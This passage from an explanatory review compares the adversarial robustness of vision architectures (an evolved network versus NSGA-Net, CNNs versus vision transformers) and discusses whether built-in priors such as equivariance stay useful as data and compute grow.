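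Both networks then underwent adversarial training with the same recipe. Under AutoAttack, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, the evolved network classified 34.0 per cent of all test images correctly and NSGA-Net about 40 per cent. The abstract gives 40 per cent as the evolved network's overall accuracy, but that figure counts only the images it had classified correctly before the attack. The evolved network did better than NSGA-Net when the overall length of the change was limited to 0.5, classifying about 60 per cent of the images correctly compared with about 52 per cent, although this test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

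An architecture can thus help against one kind of perturbation and hurt against another, even after identical training. The comparison doesn't fully isolate architecture, because the evolved network has 26.7 million weights and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the shared training procedure suits smaller networks and that one tailored to their network would improve their result.

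### Do built-in priors lose their value as data grows?

The success of scale has led many engineers to expect that a built-in assumption will eventually become useless or even harmful, because the network learns the same thing from a large enough dataset. Accuracy on ordinary images fits this view. The review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes how ViTs start to outperform ResNets once the pretraining dataset is large enough. ConViT's lead over an ordinary ViT likewise shrank as the training set grew.

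Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested the argument more carefully in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They trained two kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects move when they collide. One had a built-in symmetry, so that rotating or shifting the whole scene rotated or shifted the prediction in the same way. The other had to learn this symmetry. The group varied network size, the number of training examples and training length.

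The built-in symmetry helped when there were few examples. Ordinary transformers could catch up if they trained long enough on rotated and shifted copies of the examples, which supports the view that data can replace a prior. But that extra training takes computing power, and when the networks had equal computing budgets, those with the built-in symmetry did better at every budget tested. A prior can therefore remain useful at scale by saving computation, even when there is enough data to learn the same thing.

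This result may not apply to human-like vision. The laws of motion obey the symmetry exactly, so building it in does not reduce accuracy. The assumptions in a brain-like classifier are only approximately true of photographs, and building them in can reduce accuracy, as it did for VOneNet on clean images. Brehmer's experiment also measured prediction error on ordinary examples, and a prior that reduces the computation needed to predict those does not necessarily make a network harder to attack.

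Many practical problems also never have enough data to replace a prior. A hospital, for example, may have only a few thousand scans of a rare condition. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) attributes the advantage of CNNs on limited data to their local connections and shared weights.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) extends the comparison to robustness. The study adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, with between 5 and 90 million weights, on six small datasets using two loss functions and three training procedures, for a total of 1,440 combinations. It trained them only against perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel, then tested them on clean images, common corruptions, and perturbations under three kinds of size limit. CNNs pretrained on a large labelled dataset often did best, and CNNs were more robust overall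 than attention-based networks. Designs that mix convolution with attention also looked promising.

The networks in this experiment were pretrained on ImageNet or a larger dataset, then fine-tuned on the small datasets. The convolutional prior therefore still helped after training on a lot of data, at least in networks of moderate size. But the networks' pretraining also differed, and this could matter more than their architecture. When the researchers fine-tuned only briefly, or adjusted only the last layer, networks that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet clearly did best.
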